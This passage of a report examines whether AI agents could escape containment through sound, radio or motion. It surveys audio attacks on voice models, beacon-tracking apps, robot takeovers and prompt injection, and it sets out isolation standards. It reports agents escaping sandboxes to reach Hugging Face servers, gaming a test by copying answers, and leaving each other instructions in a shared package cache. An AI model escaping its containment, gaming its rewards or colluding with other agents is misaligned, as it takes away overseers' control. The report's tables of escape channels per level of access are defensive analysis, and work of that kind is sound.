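| Filter, resample or otherwise distort the audio and see how much the output changes | Little better than guessing |
| Measure how attention is divided between the recording and the request | Caught 93% of attacks; 98% of alarms were correct |

The self-check failed almost completely when the attack made the model refuse to help or say that it couldn't hear. Such answers look normal, and nothing in the text suggests an outside instruction. The self-check did better when the answer was openly malicious.

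Measuring attention was clearly the best of the five, but an attacker who knew about the detector could make a recording that drew less of the model's attention. The detector then caught only 69% of attacks, while the attack's success rate fell by at most 10 percentage points. The method also requires access to the model's internals, so a customer who rents a model through an online service can't use it without the provider's help.

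The 98% figure would also be much lower in everyday use, where most recordings are harmless. If the test used equal numbers of clean and doctored recordings, the figure implies false alarms on about 2% of the clean ones. With one doctored recording in every thousand, the detector would raise about 20 false alarms for every correct one. That may be tolerable if an alarm only makes the agent ask before it sends an email, but not if it blocks the recording.

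### When the AI system is the sender

People carried out the attacks in all of these studies. An AI system could use these attacks to command other devices only if it could produce the same signals, which would be much easier for some attacks than for others.

Every voice agent can produce ordinary speech, so the attack in *Alexa versus Alexa* is the easiest for an agent to reproduce. Near-ultrasonic commands need only an ordinary loudspeaker, but the sender has to control the exact waveform, which a model that only writes text can't do. Even an agent with access to the audio system would have to correct for the microphone and the room, as Ling and colleagues did.

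DolphinAttack mostly needs special hardware. An unmodified Samsung phone could command an Apple Watch only from about 2 centimetres away. Adding an external amplifier and an ultrasonic transducer increased the range to 27 centimetres. Light Commands needs a laser, which an ordinary voice agent doesn't have.

An agent that edits audio files and passes them to other agents could in principle use something like AudioHijack. It would need the weights of the target or a related model, and a lot of computing power. Chen and colleagues needed between half an hour and almost two hours on two data-centre GPUs to prepare a single recording, even for the smallest model they tested. An operator can make this much harder by restricting the agent's access to model weights and GPUs.

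Spoken commands are harder to rule out because the agent has to be able to talk. The simplest protection is to remove other voice-controlled devices from the room or switch off their microphones. Esposito and colleagues note that muting the Echo's microphone stops their attack completely, but 16 of the 18 Echo owners they surveyed rarely or never muted it.

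## What devices and AI agents in use have been observed to do

The largest known use of inaudible sound outside the laboratory was for advertising. By 2015, several companies were placing coded tones between 18 and 20 kHz, called beacons, in shops and recordings, and supplying phone apps with software to detect them. A phone that picked up a beacon could reveal where its owner was or what was on television. People installed the receiver themselves when they downloaded these apps, whereas in the air-gap experiments the researchers had to install it.

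### Phone apps that listened for beacons

Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2017) reverse-engineered the software of three such companies in *Privacy Threats through Ultrasonic Side Channels on Mobile Devices*. Shopkick rewarded people for walking into partner shops, and Lisnr sent vouchers and messages to people at festivals and sports events. Users of both broadly knew that the app listened. SilverPush wanted to mark television advertisements so that it could tell which phones were in the room. Its code was built into other companies' apps with no notice to users.

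The team compared the code of 1.3 million Android apps with known samples and found SilverPush's code in 39, all from India or the Philippines. A further search of apps that virus scanners had labelled as SilverPush brought the total to 234 by January 2017. Two of the apps had at least a million downloads each, and others carried the McDonald's and Krispy Kreme brands.

The paper's abstract says these 234 apps were "constantly listening", which is a little stronger than the evidence. The team found the listening code and worked out what it did, but they did not catch 234 apps recording. They also looked for the beacons themselves, with mixed results:

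- Four of the 35 shops they visited in two European cities were playing Shopkick's signal.
- Lisnr's beacons turned up in web recordings of events where the company had taken part.
- About 140 hours of television from 38 channels in seven countries contained no beacons.
- The 500 most popular websites worldwide, in India and in the Philippines contained none either.

The television result is stronger evidence than most negative results on this subject because the team's detector had worked on other beacons. If the channels had carried a beacon even once every two days of airtime on average, 140 hours of recording would have had about a 95% chance of catching one. This estimate assumes that the recordings preserved any beacons, and some could not have. The team recorded the channels over the internet, and several had no sound above 18 kHz, probably because audio compression discards sound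 that people can't hear. Compression is also a problem for advertisers, since a typical terrestrial broadcast that the team examined had no sound above 17 kHz.

Arp and colleagues also tested how well people notice beacons, which the air-gap papers mostly omit. Twenty volunteers watched videos with 18 kHz beacons in the sound, knowing they were there. Nobody spotted them reliably. Two people in their twenties did best, noting 17 and 6 of the 26 beacons. But all twenty heard the loudest beacons when nothing else was playing, so much of the masking came from the other sound. Five phones and tablets two metres from the television picked up almost all the beacons, even when they were 5 dB weaker than the programme.

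In March 2016, a year before the survey came out, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission wrote to 12 developers whose apps appeared to contain the SilverPush code (FTC, 2016). The apps asked for permission to use the microphone without any obvious need for it, and did not disclose that they could monitor television viewing. The staff objected to this secrecy rather than to the ultrasound itself, and warned developers that they might be breaking consumer-protection law if they stated or implied that their apps collected no such data. SilverPush had said publicly that its service was not in use in the United States.

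CBS News' *Google removes apps that use ultrasonic frequencies to track users* reports that, after the survey, Google confirmed the apps had all been suspended or updated to meet its privacy policies. Beacons were still allowed on Android as long as the app disclosed its microphone use. The developers of the McDonald's and Krispy Kreme apps had already removed the beacon code. SilverPush said it had not used the beacons since late 2015, according to Silicon UK's *Millions Of Android Devices ‘Covertly Listening For Audio Beacons’*. That would explain why no beacons were found on the television channels. Arp and colleagues still considered the technology a threat because the receivers were already on people's phones.

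More recent evidence of covert tracking involves radio. *Your Signal, Their Data* (2025) examined code libraries in Android apps that scan for nearby wireless devices. These libraries can follow the headphones or AirTags of people who never installed the app, and 14% of the libraries linked a phone's resettable advertising identifier to a permanent one, so resetting it no longer stopped the tracking. It is unclear whether radio tracking displaced ultrasound, but a tracker that can use the phone's radios has little need for a shop loudspeaker to emit a signal.

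### Two voice agents that switched from speech to tones

A video that spread widely in early 2025 showed two AI voice agents beginning a conversation in ordinary speech. One mentioned that it was an AI, the other proposed a more efficient way to talk, and both switched to bursts of electronic tones. Many viewers took the tones for a secret language the agents had invented.

ElevenLabs' *What happens when two AI voice assistants have a conversation?* credits GibberLink to two developers, Boris Starkov and Anton Pidkuiko, who built it at a hackathon the company held in London. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Gibberlink*, explains that each agent had a tool for switching from speech to tones and instructions about when to use it. The agent had to recognise that the other speaker was an AI, and the other speaker had to agree to switch. The tones came from ggwave, an existing program that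 sends data as sound.

The models therefore decided only whether the conditions were met. They did not design the code or compose the sound, and they had permission to use it. The communication was not hidden either. ElevenLabs' *Gibberlink* calls the project "AI's secret language" but also states that humans can hear the sound, and anyone can decode a recording because the software is open source.

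In earlier laboratory work, Hanspach and Goetz sent data between laptops by sound, but a conventional program controlled the exchange. In GibberLink, language models controlled it, using speakers, microphones and telephone lines, once somebody had given them the tool. The signal is audible, so someone listening in on the call would know that the agents were exchanging something, but would need the software to find out what.

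### Robots that send data home

At least one robot on sale sends out data without telling its owner, but it does so over the internet rather than through a physical side channel. For *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, Mayoral-Vilches (2025) dismantled a G1, a humanoid made by the Chinese company Unitree, analysed its software and monitored its network traffic. Every 300 seconds, the robot sent information, including sound, images, spatial data and motor readings, to outside servers without notifying the user or asking for consent.

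A later survey, *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), describes this traffic as regular reports on the joints, battery and motion sensors, along with repeated audio capture. The connections were encrypted, so an owner who checked the network could see that data was leaving but not what it contained.

Mayoral-Vilches calls the robot a trojan horse, but the observed traffic doesn't establish why the data is sent, since manufacturers also collect such data for maintenance. Mayoral-Vilches works for Alias Robotics, a robot-security company, and argues that humanoids need AI-based security tools, so the company has some interest in an alarming interpretation.

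The study also put an AI agent on the robot and had it map the manufacturer's cloud servers and prepare an attack on them. This is closer than the data collection to an AI system reaching systems outside the robot it runs on. But a person installed the agent and set the task, and the agent used the robot's existing network connection.

### Taking over a robot by Bluetooth

In September 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw that gave an attacker complete control of several Unitree robot models, both humanoid and four-legged. The flaw was in the Bluetooth interface that owners use to set up the robots. According to IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*, the researchers warned that an infected robot could find others within Bluetooth range and infect them too. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), a companion paper to the G1 study,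 adds the R1 to the list of affected models.

On 27 August 2026 another researcher, Olivier Laflamme, published a second takeover, of the G1 EDU. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity agency's database of flaws, rates the flaw as high severity and confirms that someone nearby could gain full control without pairing or a password, including control of the computer that runs the robot's movement, cameras and speakers. Laflamme also says one robot could pass the attack to the next, but Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) points out that the evidence is a test with two robots in one room.

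Unitree fixed part of the flaw, in its cloud service, in July 2026, before Laflamme published. New robot software released on 1 September reportedly blocks the rest, but Laflamme has not checked this. Robots without the update may still be vulnerable.

Attackers can also get into a robot through its AI model. At a 2025 event of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hacker association, Shipei Qu, Zikai Xu and Xuangan Xiao presented attacks on Unitree robots through Bluetooth, long-range radio, web connections and cloud services. They also took full control of a robot by prompt injection, slipping instructions into what its AI agent reads or hears. The hidden commands that researchers have played to voice assistants also deliver instructions, but here the instruction led to control of the whole machine.

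### Why an attacker would start with the network

All of these are ordinary weaknesses in networks, wireless links and software, and they give an attacker large advantages over the channels that laboratories built from fans and gyroscopes. Most of the laboratory channels only work once malware is on the machine, whereas an attacker can use the Bluetooth takeover to put it there. The takeover works on the robot as sold, and the attacker needs no special receiver and doesn't have to account for furniture or background noise. Once in control, the attacker can use the robot's own network connection, which is far faster than the laboratory channel that sent half a bit per second through a table.

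Anyone who extracted the digital certificate from one Shark robot vacuum could use it to send commands to others. The researcher who found this flaw gained control of a second vacuum, including the live camera and map of the home on models that had them. The manufacturer fixed the flaw in July 2026. Anyone on the internal Wi-Fi of the Vision 60, a four-legged robot used by armed forces, could watch its cameras and steer it without logging in. INCIBE's advisory lists no fix, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.

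The same article reports figures from a database of publicly disclosed flaws in robots, drones and their AI software. A group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference opened the database on 2 December 2026. Of the 1,134 flaws assessed, 897 (79%) can be exploited over a network or from nearby, and only 8 require touching the hardware. About half of the 255 flaws specific to robots had a confirmed fix, compared with 90% of those in AI software.

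The database probably understates physical side channels, because it counts flaws reported in particular products, and a noisy motor isn't normally a reportable flaw. The figures therefore aren't evidence that such channels are rare, though they do show that a robot's owner has plenty of other flaws that are easier to fix first. A robot with Bluetooth switched on isn't air-gapped in any useful sense, even with its network cable unplugged.

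### A circuit that turned into a radio

In all the cases so far, a person thought of using the channel. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors* (Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, 2002) describes the best-known exception, which involved no AI agent.

Researchers used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady repeating signal. The search ran on a real circuit board with electronic switches that could connect its transistors in different ways. It tried many arrangements, scored each by its output, kept the better ones and varied them to make the next generation.

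Some high-scoring circuits were picking up radio signals from nearby computers and amplifying them, with the board's wiring as the antenna, rather than working as oscillators. The search kept them because their output looked right, though nobody had included a radio among the possible solutions.

This is good evidence for one part of the containment problem, that a search that tests candidates on real hardware can use physical effects its designers never listed. The search keeps whatever raises the score, so it doesn't have to understand radio or have desires. A designer who checks the intended parts one by one could easily miss such an effect, which supports Lampson's doubt about finding every channel.

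The circuit is weak evidence about AI agents because it received a signal but did not send one, and the signal carried no message. More importantly, the search could rewire the hardware directly and got a score after every attempt. A language model that writes text or calls tools has neither advantage in normal use. A robot controller trained by trial and error is a closer match, but only if it trains on a physical robot. In a simulator, it can exploit only the effects the programmers included, and few would simulate the radio noise from a monitor.

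The experiment is therefore most relevant to training. If a developer rewards a system for results on real equipment, training may favour behaviour that uses stray physical effects to improve those results. It is unknown whether this has happened with a modern AI system through sound, radio or motion.

### Agents that tested their own containment

In a much more recent case, AI agents in separate virtual machines, which are meant to behave like separate computers, passed test secrets to each other through hardware they shared. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October 2026, reports that this happened in a red-teaming exercise in which the company had its strongest models attack their own containment.

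AI systems operated both ends of this covert channel, whereas people wrote the programs in the air-gap experiments. The operator had put the receiving agent there.

OpenAI asked the agents to look for weaknesses, so the exercise shows that they were able to do this but not whether they would do it unasked. The signal also stayed inside shared hardware, so it did not have to cross a room, be detectable over background noise or reach a phone in somebody's pocket. The result therefore doesn't imply that an agent could send a signal with a speaker or a motor, which it would also need access to.

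Agents have left containment without being asked to test it, but not by a physical route. According to OpenAI, in July 2026 its models used stolen credentials and previously unknown software flaws to get out of a test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

OpenAI's investigation also found that agents in one training run increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings when their intended tools were missing or broken, and sometimes earned a reward for it, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. One agent broke into the program it was supposed to recreate, copied the answer and got credit for completing the task. Selection worked much as it did in Bird and Layzell's circuit experiment, except that these agents found software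 flaws instead of radio signals.

### No known case, and hardly any tests

As of early December 2026, no public report appears to describe an AI agent that used sound, radio or motion to leave containment. GibberLink's agents had permission to use sound and were not contained. The agents in OpenAI's exercise used shared hardware, and the ones that reached Hugging Face used software.

How reassuring this is depends on whether anyone would have noticed. Sound and radio usually leave no record, whereas software at least leaves logs. Even logs did not lead to quick action before the Hugging Face intrusion. An internal team had seen agents using a software repository as an improvised message board about a month before a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. The staff who handled the alert traced it to the same message board and decided the test could continue, Axios reports.

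There are also few published tests that could have shown an agent using a physical side channel. A direct test would give an agent a speaker or a motor, block its other channels, give it a reason to communicate, and record the output. No such study seems to have been published. Most tests of AI agents run on servers in data centres, which rarely have a loudspeaker, so the agents have had little opportunity to use sound.

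Mayoral-Vilches quotes a 2025 survey that found "no major, publicly documented cyberattacks have targeted humanoids to date", but points out that companies had deployed only small numbers of humanoids, mostly in controlled pilot projects. With so few targets, the lack of documented attacks is weak evidence of how hard such attacks are.

The agents' success with software makes the lack of observed physical escapes still harder to interpret. An agent that can reach the internet through a software flaw has no reason to use a slow physical channel, even if it is able to. As developers close the software routes, a lack of physical escapes will become better evidence that agents can't use physical channels, provided that someone is recording the room.

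## Which channels are open to an agent, given what it controls

The senders in the published experiments had very different amounts of access. In *Alexa versus Alexa*, the attacker only had to make a loudspeaker play the right words. Hanspach and Goetz had to choose the exact sound a laptop played, and the experiments with fans, screens and memory chips needed a program running on the machine. The USB experiment, SPECTER, needed administrator rights as well. Chan and colleagues, who leaked data through a robot's movements, started with malware that controlled the motors.

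An AI agent has whatever access its designer gives it, so the designer can compare that access with what each channel needed. In the table below, a channel is "ruled out" if the published experiment needed access that the agent lacks, though another route may exist. "Possible in principle" means only that the agent has the access that the sender in the experiment had. That sender was nearly always a person or a conventional program.

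| What the agent controls | Published channels ruled out | Possible in principle | Restriction that would close them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only, in a plain font | Sound, radio, magnetism, USB power and movement | Information hidden in the choice of words, which leaves through the intended output | Limit who and what receives the text |
| Speech through a fixed synthesiser | Near-ultrasound, data tones and doctored recordings; everything that needs code or motors | The same, plus spoken commands to other voice-controlled devices | Remove or mute those devices, or make them ask for confirmation on a screen |
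| Any sound the speaker can play | Fans, screens, memory wiring, video cables, magnetic fields, USB power, motors | The same, plus audible data tones, and near-ultrasonic data or commands to nearby devices | Allow only approved sounds; a filter above 18 kHz closes only the inaudible part |
| Code on the device | Channels that need parts the device lacks | Fan noise, screen whine, radio from memory or video cables, a GPU's magnetic field, USB power (with administrator rights), and sound if the code can reach the speaker | Run the code on another machine, away from phones and other receivers |
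| Motors | Everything above, if the agent has no speaker and can't run code | Small deviations in movement that a camera can read | Let the agent name the task while separate software chooses the exact path and timing |

Some agents belong in more than one row. A coding agent on a laptop can often use the speaker too, though a robot's model may control motors without being able to run code. An agent's row also depends on what happens to its output. A model that only writes text moves to the second row if another program reads the text aloud, and to the fourth if something executes it. *TEMPEST-LoRa* used a set of specially prepared images as the sender, so an agent that is allowed to display any image already has some of the access in the fourth row.

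Even if an agent cannot control motors directly and can only name tasks, its choice of task can carry information, just as a choice of words can.

The table covers only the signals an agent can send. An agent's exposure to hidden audio commands depends on what it can hear, and an outsider can play them without having any access to the agent. A chatbot that takes dictation may be as easy to reach as a robot with the same microphone, although the robot can do more harm if it obeys.

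Keeping secrets away from the agent helps in every row. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) points out that credentials can't leak from a sandbox they never enter, whatever causes the attempt to extract them. Willison's software weblog (2026) describes sandbox servers that log in to other services on the agent's behalf without showing it the password. This prevents leaks through a loudspeaker or a robot arm just as well as leaks through a network connection. It doesn't protect anything the user tells the agent directly, such as a diagnosis.

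### Whether the restrictions hold

All of this assumes that the agent stays within the access it was given, and in 2026 several capable agents did not. In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) reviews the incidents and mostly tries to assess other people's arguments about them. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face escaped their sandbox through the only network route they were allowed, a proxy that supplied software packages.

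Green criticizes OpenAI's response. The security team acted only in early July, when the agents' traffic crashed the proxy. It then rebuilt the machine without fixing an operating system flaw that had been public for weeks. By 19 July the agents had administrator rights on a research cluster. In September OpenAI paused training runs of its latest internal model because an agent had reached a remote chatbot through DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. Green thinks the known incidents may be a small part of the total, since outside investigators keep finding traces of agents on public websites.

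Green, quoted by Willison, describes agents in separate sandboxes that left instructions for each other in a shared package cache, a store of downloaded software. The instructions changed what the recipients did. Green compares this to a computer worm and argues that personal agents connected by email, chat and shared documents would create the same conditions. The example is relevant to physical channels because the sandboxes, though separate, shared something the agents could write to and read. Two voice agents in one room share the air in a similar way, though nobody has tested this analogy.

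Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes a test by the security company Trail of Bits in which GPT 5.6-Cyber repeatedly escaped from a virtual machine. The agents in OpenAI's red-teaming exercise also escaped from hardened virtual machines and found new paths to the internet. The Trail of Bits tester concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine can't contain an agent with strong hacking skills, and that even a display gives the agent more to attack. PIXHELL and TrojPix also used the display to transmit, which is another reason to remove it from a machine that runs an agent's code.

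Part of the disagreement is about what failed. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, observe that AI safety researchers have mostly seen an alignment crisis, and look for a position between theirs and the cybersecurity community's. The security researcher Thomas Ptacek, also quoted by Willison, blames the enclosure. He believes that an openly available 2025 model with suitable tools could escape and attack in the same way on most networks.

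That criticism applies to bad sandboxes, and several researchers still want good ones. Johann Rehberger reported an attack that got past a coding agent's built-in safety check 80% of the time, and in response recommended a sandbox, restricted network access and monitoring. *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) cites experts who think well-established security practices can largely control the risk. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) treats sandboxing as one layer, alongside alignment, blocking safeguards and monitoring. But better engineering won't remove one limit of sandboxes. *Forget the sandbox* (Sabin, 2026) points out that an agent can take unintended actions with the tools it has permission to use, without breaking out.

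The incidents that Green describes went through software and networks, so they provide little direct evidence about sound or motors. They do suggest how far to trust the fourth row. A designer who lets a capable agent run code on a device should probably assume that the agent may gain administrator rights and use of every part of the machine. Willison describes an "external sandbox", in which the agent's code runs apart from the agent. This helps against physical channels only if the sandbox is on different hardware, because a sandbox on the same machine uses the same memory, processor and fans.

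### A home voice agent, with and without a fixed voice

Suppose a voice agent sits on a kitchen counter. It answers questions and has access to the family's calendar, but it can't control anything else in the house. A smart speaker on a nearby shelf can work the lights, make phone calls and unlock the front door. The family's phones are usually in the room.

In one version of the product, the agent writes text and a separate program reads it aloud in a single voice, at a volume the family sets. The agent can't produce near-ultrasound or data tones, so it can't use the published sound channels to laptops, watches and phone gyroscopes. It can still talk to the smart speaker. The main *Alexa versus Alexa* tests played commands through the Echo's own loudspeaker, but smart speakers are designed to respond to voices across a room, so distance is unlikely to matter much.

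In this version, the family's main protection is that they can hear the agent, so the risk is greatest when the house is empty. Muting the smart speaker removes the risk, and so would a lock that requires confirmation on a phone. Because the agent has only one voice, the family can also check whether the smart speaker's voice recognition rejects that voice.

Now suppose the manufacturer lets the agent play any audio file, perhaps for music and sound effects. The hardware hasn't changed, but the agent now has the access that Hanspach and Goetz's sender had. Their near-ultrasonic signal would easily cross a kitchen. Near-ultrasonic commands like those Ling and colleagues tested also become possible in principle. The family can no longer rely on hearing what the agent does, and testing the smart speaker with one voice proves little when the agent can play others.

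The agent's loudspeaker may reproduce near-ultrasound badly, which the manufacturer can measure. The agent also needs an audio file, and a model that can't run code or generate sound directly can't make one. But it can play a file that somebody else made, so an outsider could use the agent to send a signal even if the agent has no bad intent.

Most of the extra risk is avoidable because the agent doesn't need the permission. It could name a song and let a separate player fetch it from a fixed catalogue, with a filter that removes sound above 18 kHz and that the agent can't change. The family would lose almost nothing. A song can still contain an audible signal, so the fixed synthesiser remains the tighter restriction. Both versions have the same microphone, so they are equally vulnerable to hidden commands.

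### The objection that a receiver must be listening

In most of the air-gap experiments, the researchers installed the receiving software themselves. Nobody does that for a misbehaving agent, so a near-ultrasonic message sent in an ordinary kitchen would probably reach only devices without that software.

The best reply is that some devices are already listening. The evidence for this is good for voice assistants, since controlled tests show that real products act on commands played through loudspeakers. It is weaker for phones. The SilverPush apps turned ordinary phones into near-ultrasonic receivers, but only for that company's beacons. For a phone to receive anything from an agent, an accomplice would have to control such an app or get a new one onto the phone, and that anyone would do so is conjecture.

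Other agents may be the most capable receivers, because a language model can act on a message that nobody programmed it to expect. The package cache is evidence of this for written text. GibberLink is evidence that two agents can exchange data by sound, although a person had given both the tool for it. No published test seems to show agents setting up a sound channel without being given such a tool. Two voice agents within earshot may not need the tool, since both already understand speech.

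### The objection that network routes are easier

So far, this objection fits everything observed outside the laboratory. Agents that escaped containment did so through software flaws, stolen credentials and badly configured services, and if Ptacek is right, escaping wasn't difficult.

But the balance changes once the network routes close, and some developers have begun to close them. *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI now trains its top models on a stored copy of the web instead of the live internet. *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* (dpa-AFX, 2026) reports that more than 400 scientists signed an open letter in October calling for advanced models with hacking abilities to be air-gapped. The DNS incident came two months after the intrusion at Hugging Face, which is evidence that agents keep looking for other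 routes.

A blocked agent might turn to sound, radio or movement, but this is conjecture. In a data centre, it could in principle send radio signals from the memory wiring, but somebody would have to bring a receiver. An agent whose network connection is open but closely monitored might also use a physical channel, because the signal wouldn't appear in the traffic logs, though this too is speculation.

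In a home, the network usually stays open because the agent needs it. The objection is then strong against secret data transfers, since the agent can send out a password much faster over the internet. But it is weak against spoken commands, because the kitchen agent could use the smart speaker to gain control of a lock, which its own internet connection doesn't give it.

### The objection that the rates are too low to matter

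Most of the measured rates are far too low for copying a large model. The exception is radio from a video cable, as in the TrojPix tests. An agent that can run code on a machine with a monitor has the access that channel needs, so the objection about low rates doesn't apply there, at least when the receiver is close.

The slower channels can still be enough for a short message. Leaving aside errors and repeats, a 256-bit key would take 26 seconds at the robot arm's fastest error-free rate, 51 seconds at the drone's top rate, and about 17 minutes through fan noise. A spoken command to unlock a door takes a few seconds, and its bit rate hardly matters.

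The measurements support this reply only on the transfer itself. They can't establish that an agent would hold a secret worth sending, pick out the part that matters and find a receiver that knows what it means. Schroeder de Witt's argument about the one damaging fact is theoretical. The instructions in the package cache changed other agents' behaviour, but they were written text in a store with plenty of room, so this isn't evidence that a few bits would have had the same effect.

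## Isolation by removing devices, shielding and limiting bandwidth

The cheapest way to close a physical channel is to remove the part that sends or receives the signal, and the most expensive is to build a shielded room around the machine. Most of the detailed public advice comes from work on stopping spies from stealing model weights. RAND (2024) drew on interviews with 32 experts to define five security levels for AI developers, from SL1, which should stop amateur hackers, to SL5, which could plausibly stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The levels below SL4 barely address physical channels.

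### Removing parts and banning phones

At SL4, RAND wants developers to remove every means of communication that the machines holding model weights don't need, including cameras, speakers, audio boards, Wi-Fi modules and antennas. At SL5, developers have to remove or disable these parts physically instead of switching them off in software. An AI agent with administrator rights can reverse a software setting, but it can't reconnect a speaker that someone has unplugged. OpenAI's agents gained administrator rights on a research cluster in July 2026.

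Removing peripherals barely affects a server's work. Those removed must include headphones and unpowered speakers, which MOSQUITO used as microphones, and the monitor, whose cable carried the fastest of the laboratory channels. The fans, memory and processor have to stay, though each has served as a transmitter in an experiment.

A ban on phones removes the receiver, so it works whichever part of the computer is sending, and defenders don't need to predict the method. Phones or watches picked up the signal in Fansmitter, AiR-ViBeR, GAIROSCOPE and SmartAttack, which used fan noise, vibration or ultrasound.

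At SL4, RAND bans phones, laptops and USB sticks inside or near the protected machines. Employees can sometimes get an exemption, but guests never can. The ban depends on people obeying it, so RAND adds regular searches for unauthorised devices. It also warns that it may become harder to make sure nobody is carrying any digital technology.

A phone ban covers only the room, but TrojPix reached a receiver 208 metres away. Choosing the room carefully helps a little. Under RAND's SL4, machines don't share a room with untrusted devices, can't be seen through a window and aren't near a thin wall bordering an untrusted space.

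### Filters, power and cooling

If a machine has to keep its speaker, a filter can remove sound people can't hear. A filter circuit like the one Guri and colleagues designed costs slightly more than a software filter, but an agent that takes over the operating system can't switch the circuit off.

Power cables are harder to deal with. MIRI cites an experiment in which malware sent 1,000 bits per second down a power line by varying the processor's workload. A filter on the cable has to let the mains current through, and commercial filters typically also pass signals in the kilohertz range. If the filter passes a band 10 kHz wide and the signal is as strong as the noise, each cable can carry 10,000 bits per second. The eight-rack unit in MIRI's example has 64 power cables, which together could carry 640,000 bits per second, over a hundred times what MIRI would tolerate.

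MIRI would therefore add electrical noise to each cable, which it expects to cut each cable's rate to tens of bits per second. Over 64 cables, the total would still be between several hundred and several thousand bits per second, which could use most of the allowance for the whole unit.

Cooling pipes carry sound, and the water in them carries electrical signals. MIRI proposes letting the water fall through air into a tank, so that no continuous column of water crosses the boundary. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) lists the separation of shared power, cooling and fire suppression among its open questions. A laboratory that tests an agent on one air-cooled computer can avoid the plumbing problem.

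### Secure rooms

Emanations security prevents equipment from leaking information through radio, sound or electrical signals. It relies on distance, metal shielding, filters on cables, and equipment that emits less. ICD 705, a 2010 directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, sets the main US rules for secure rooms where officials handle the most sensitive intelligence. RAND calls for equivalent protection for model weights at SL5.

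Thiergart and colleagues have adapted ICD 705 for AI. Their standard is a preliminary draft from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with security staff from AI companies and wants developers to be able to reach RAND's top level by 2028 or 2029. All the protected machines stand in "Red Zones", where

- the walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, normally without windows
- sound insulation prevents eavesdropping from outside
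- metal shielding keeps radio signals in
- power conditioning stops anyone from learning what the machines are doing through the power line
- nobody may have wireless devices, cameras, microphones or video-conferencing equipment.

Machines that process the most sensitive models also go into shielded racks. The racks must weaken radio signals by 100 dB, a factor of ten billion, at all frequencies from 1 kHz to 10 GHz. One reason the standard gives is that an advanced AI model might vary its machine's radio emissions to communicate. It cites no case of this, and none appears to be public.

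Slow magnetic fields and slow coded sounds could still get out. The rack specification starts at 1 kHz, so it doesn't cover magnetic fields as slow as the ones ODINI used. An experiment that MIRI cites found that fields changing fewer than 200 times a second got through a centimetre of copper. Distance is a better defence against these fields, because they fade within a metre or two. Sound insulation that keeps people outside from following a conversation may not stop a slow coded signal, because a receiver can detect a repeated pattern much fainter than intelligible speech.

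The draft leaves open which TEMPEST zone a Red Zone belongs to. These zones grade a space by how much a signal weakens before it reaches somewhere an eavesdropper could be, and the grade determines how much protection the equipment needs. The draft also leaves open whether racks need the full 100 dB of shielding, and whether a company's own security chief can credibly certify a room that a government would otherwise inspect.

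MIRI gives a practical reason to doubt the 100 dB figure. Some existing enclosures reach it over much of the radio range, but an AI rack needs strong airflow, thick power cables and many optical fibres, and every opening for them could leak. MIRI's own design uses cheaper metal boxes and adds jamming to compensate for the weaker shielding.

### What the NIST controls ask for

Most organisations don't build to intelligence standards. Many use NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53), a catalogue of measures. Three of its entries deal with physical or covert channels.

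- Information leakage (PE-19) asks an organisation to protect a system against leaks through electromagnetic signals. It doesn't mention sound.
- Covert channel analysis (SC-31) asks it to look for possible covert channels in the system's communications and estimate their maximum bandwidth. Optional additions are to test which ones an attacker could exploit, measure their bandwidth and reduce it.
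- Sensor capability and data (SC-42) lets it ban devices with sensors such as microphones from chosen areas, or forbid their remote activation. People also have to get a clear indication when a sensor is in use.

An organisation can follow SP 800-53 closely without looking for covert channels. According to CSF Tools' *SC-31*, covert channel analysis isn't in NIST's standard sets of controls for low-, moderate- or high-impact systems, or in the sets for industrial equipment, which would naturally apply to a factory robot. NIST's guidance, reproduced in Open Security Architecture's *SC-31 Covert Channel Analysis*, calls the analysis meaningful where information might flow between security domains without authorisation. That describes a contained AI agent quite well, so an operator would have good reason to add the analysis voluntarily.

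Other standards have the same gap. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compared the most widely used standards and found that they rarely recommend sufficient emanations controls outside classified settings. NIST's summer 2026 draft on AI data centres doesn't fill the gap yet. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a summary from the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that the draft leaves the building, power and cooling to a related initiative. It mentions physical air-gapping only as something data centres "sometimes" need.

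### Limiting how much can leave

Shielding reduces leaks that bypass the network, but even an isolated system usually has an approved way to send results out. Thiergart and colleagues keep their network air-gapped from the outside, although it may join several sites through encrypted links. Inside it, the machines with direct access to model weights form "Weight Enclaves", and hardware limits how fast data can leave each enclave. Larger transfers have to travel on encrypted physical media.

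A hardware limit is attractive because it works even if nobody notices the theft. It relies on the model being much bigger than the output people legitimately need, and the standard calls for other controls where that isn't so. The standard sets no threshold and lists the right one as another open question.

RAND's limit at SL4 is that all connections together may carry out data equal to no more than about 5% of the size of the weights in a year. At SL5, no more than 50 gigabytes a month may leave the isolated network by any route, including on disks. At that rate, a one-terabyte model would take 20 months to leave, but the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier table would take only six weeks. The monthly limit therefore makes sense only for very large models. RAND also advises developers to set limits as if the weights were at most a tenth of their actual size, because a compressed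 or partial copy may work nearly as well as the original.

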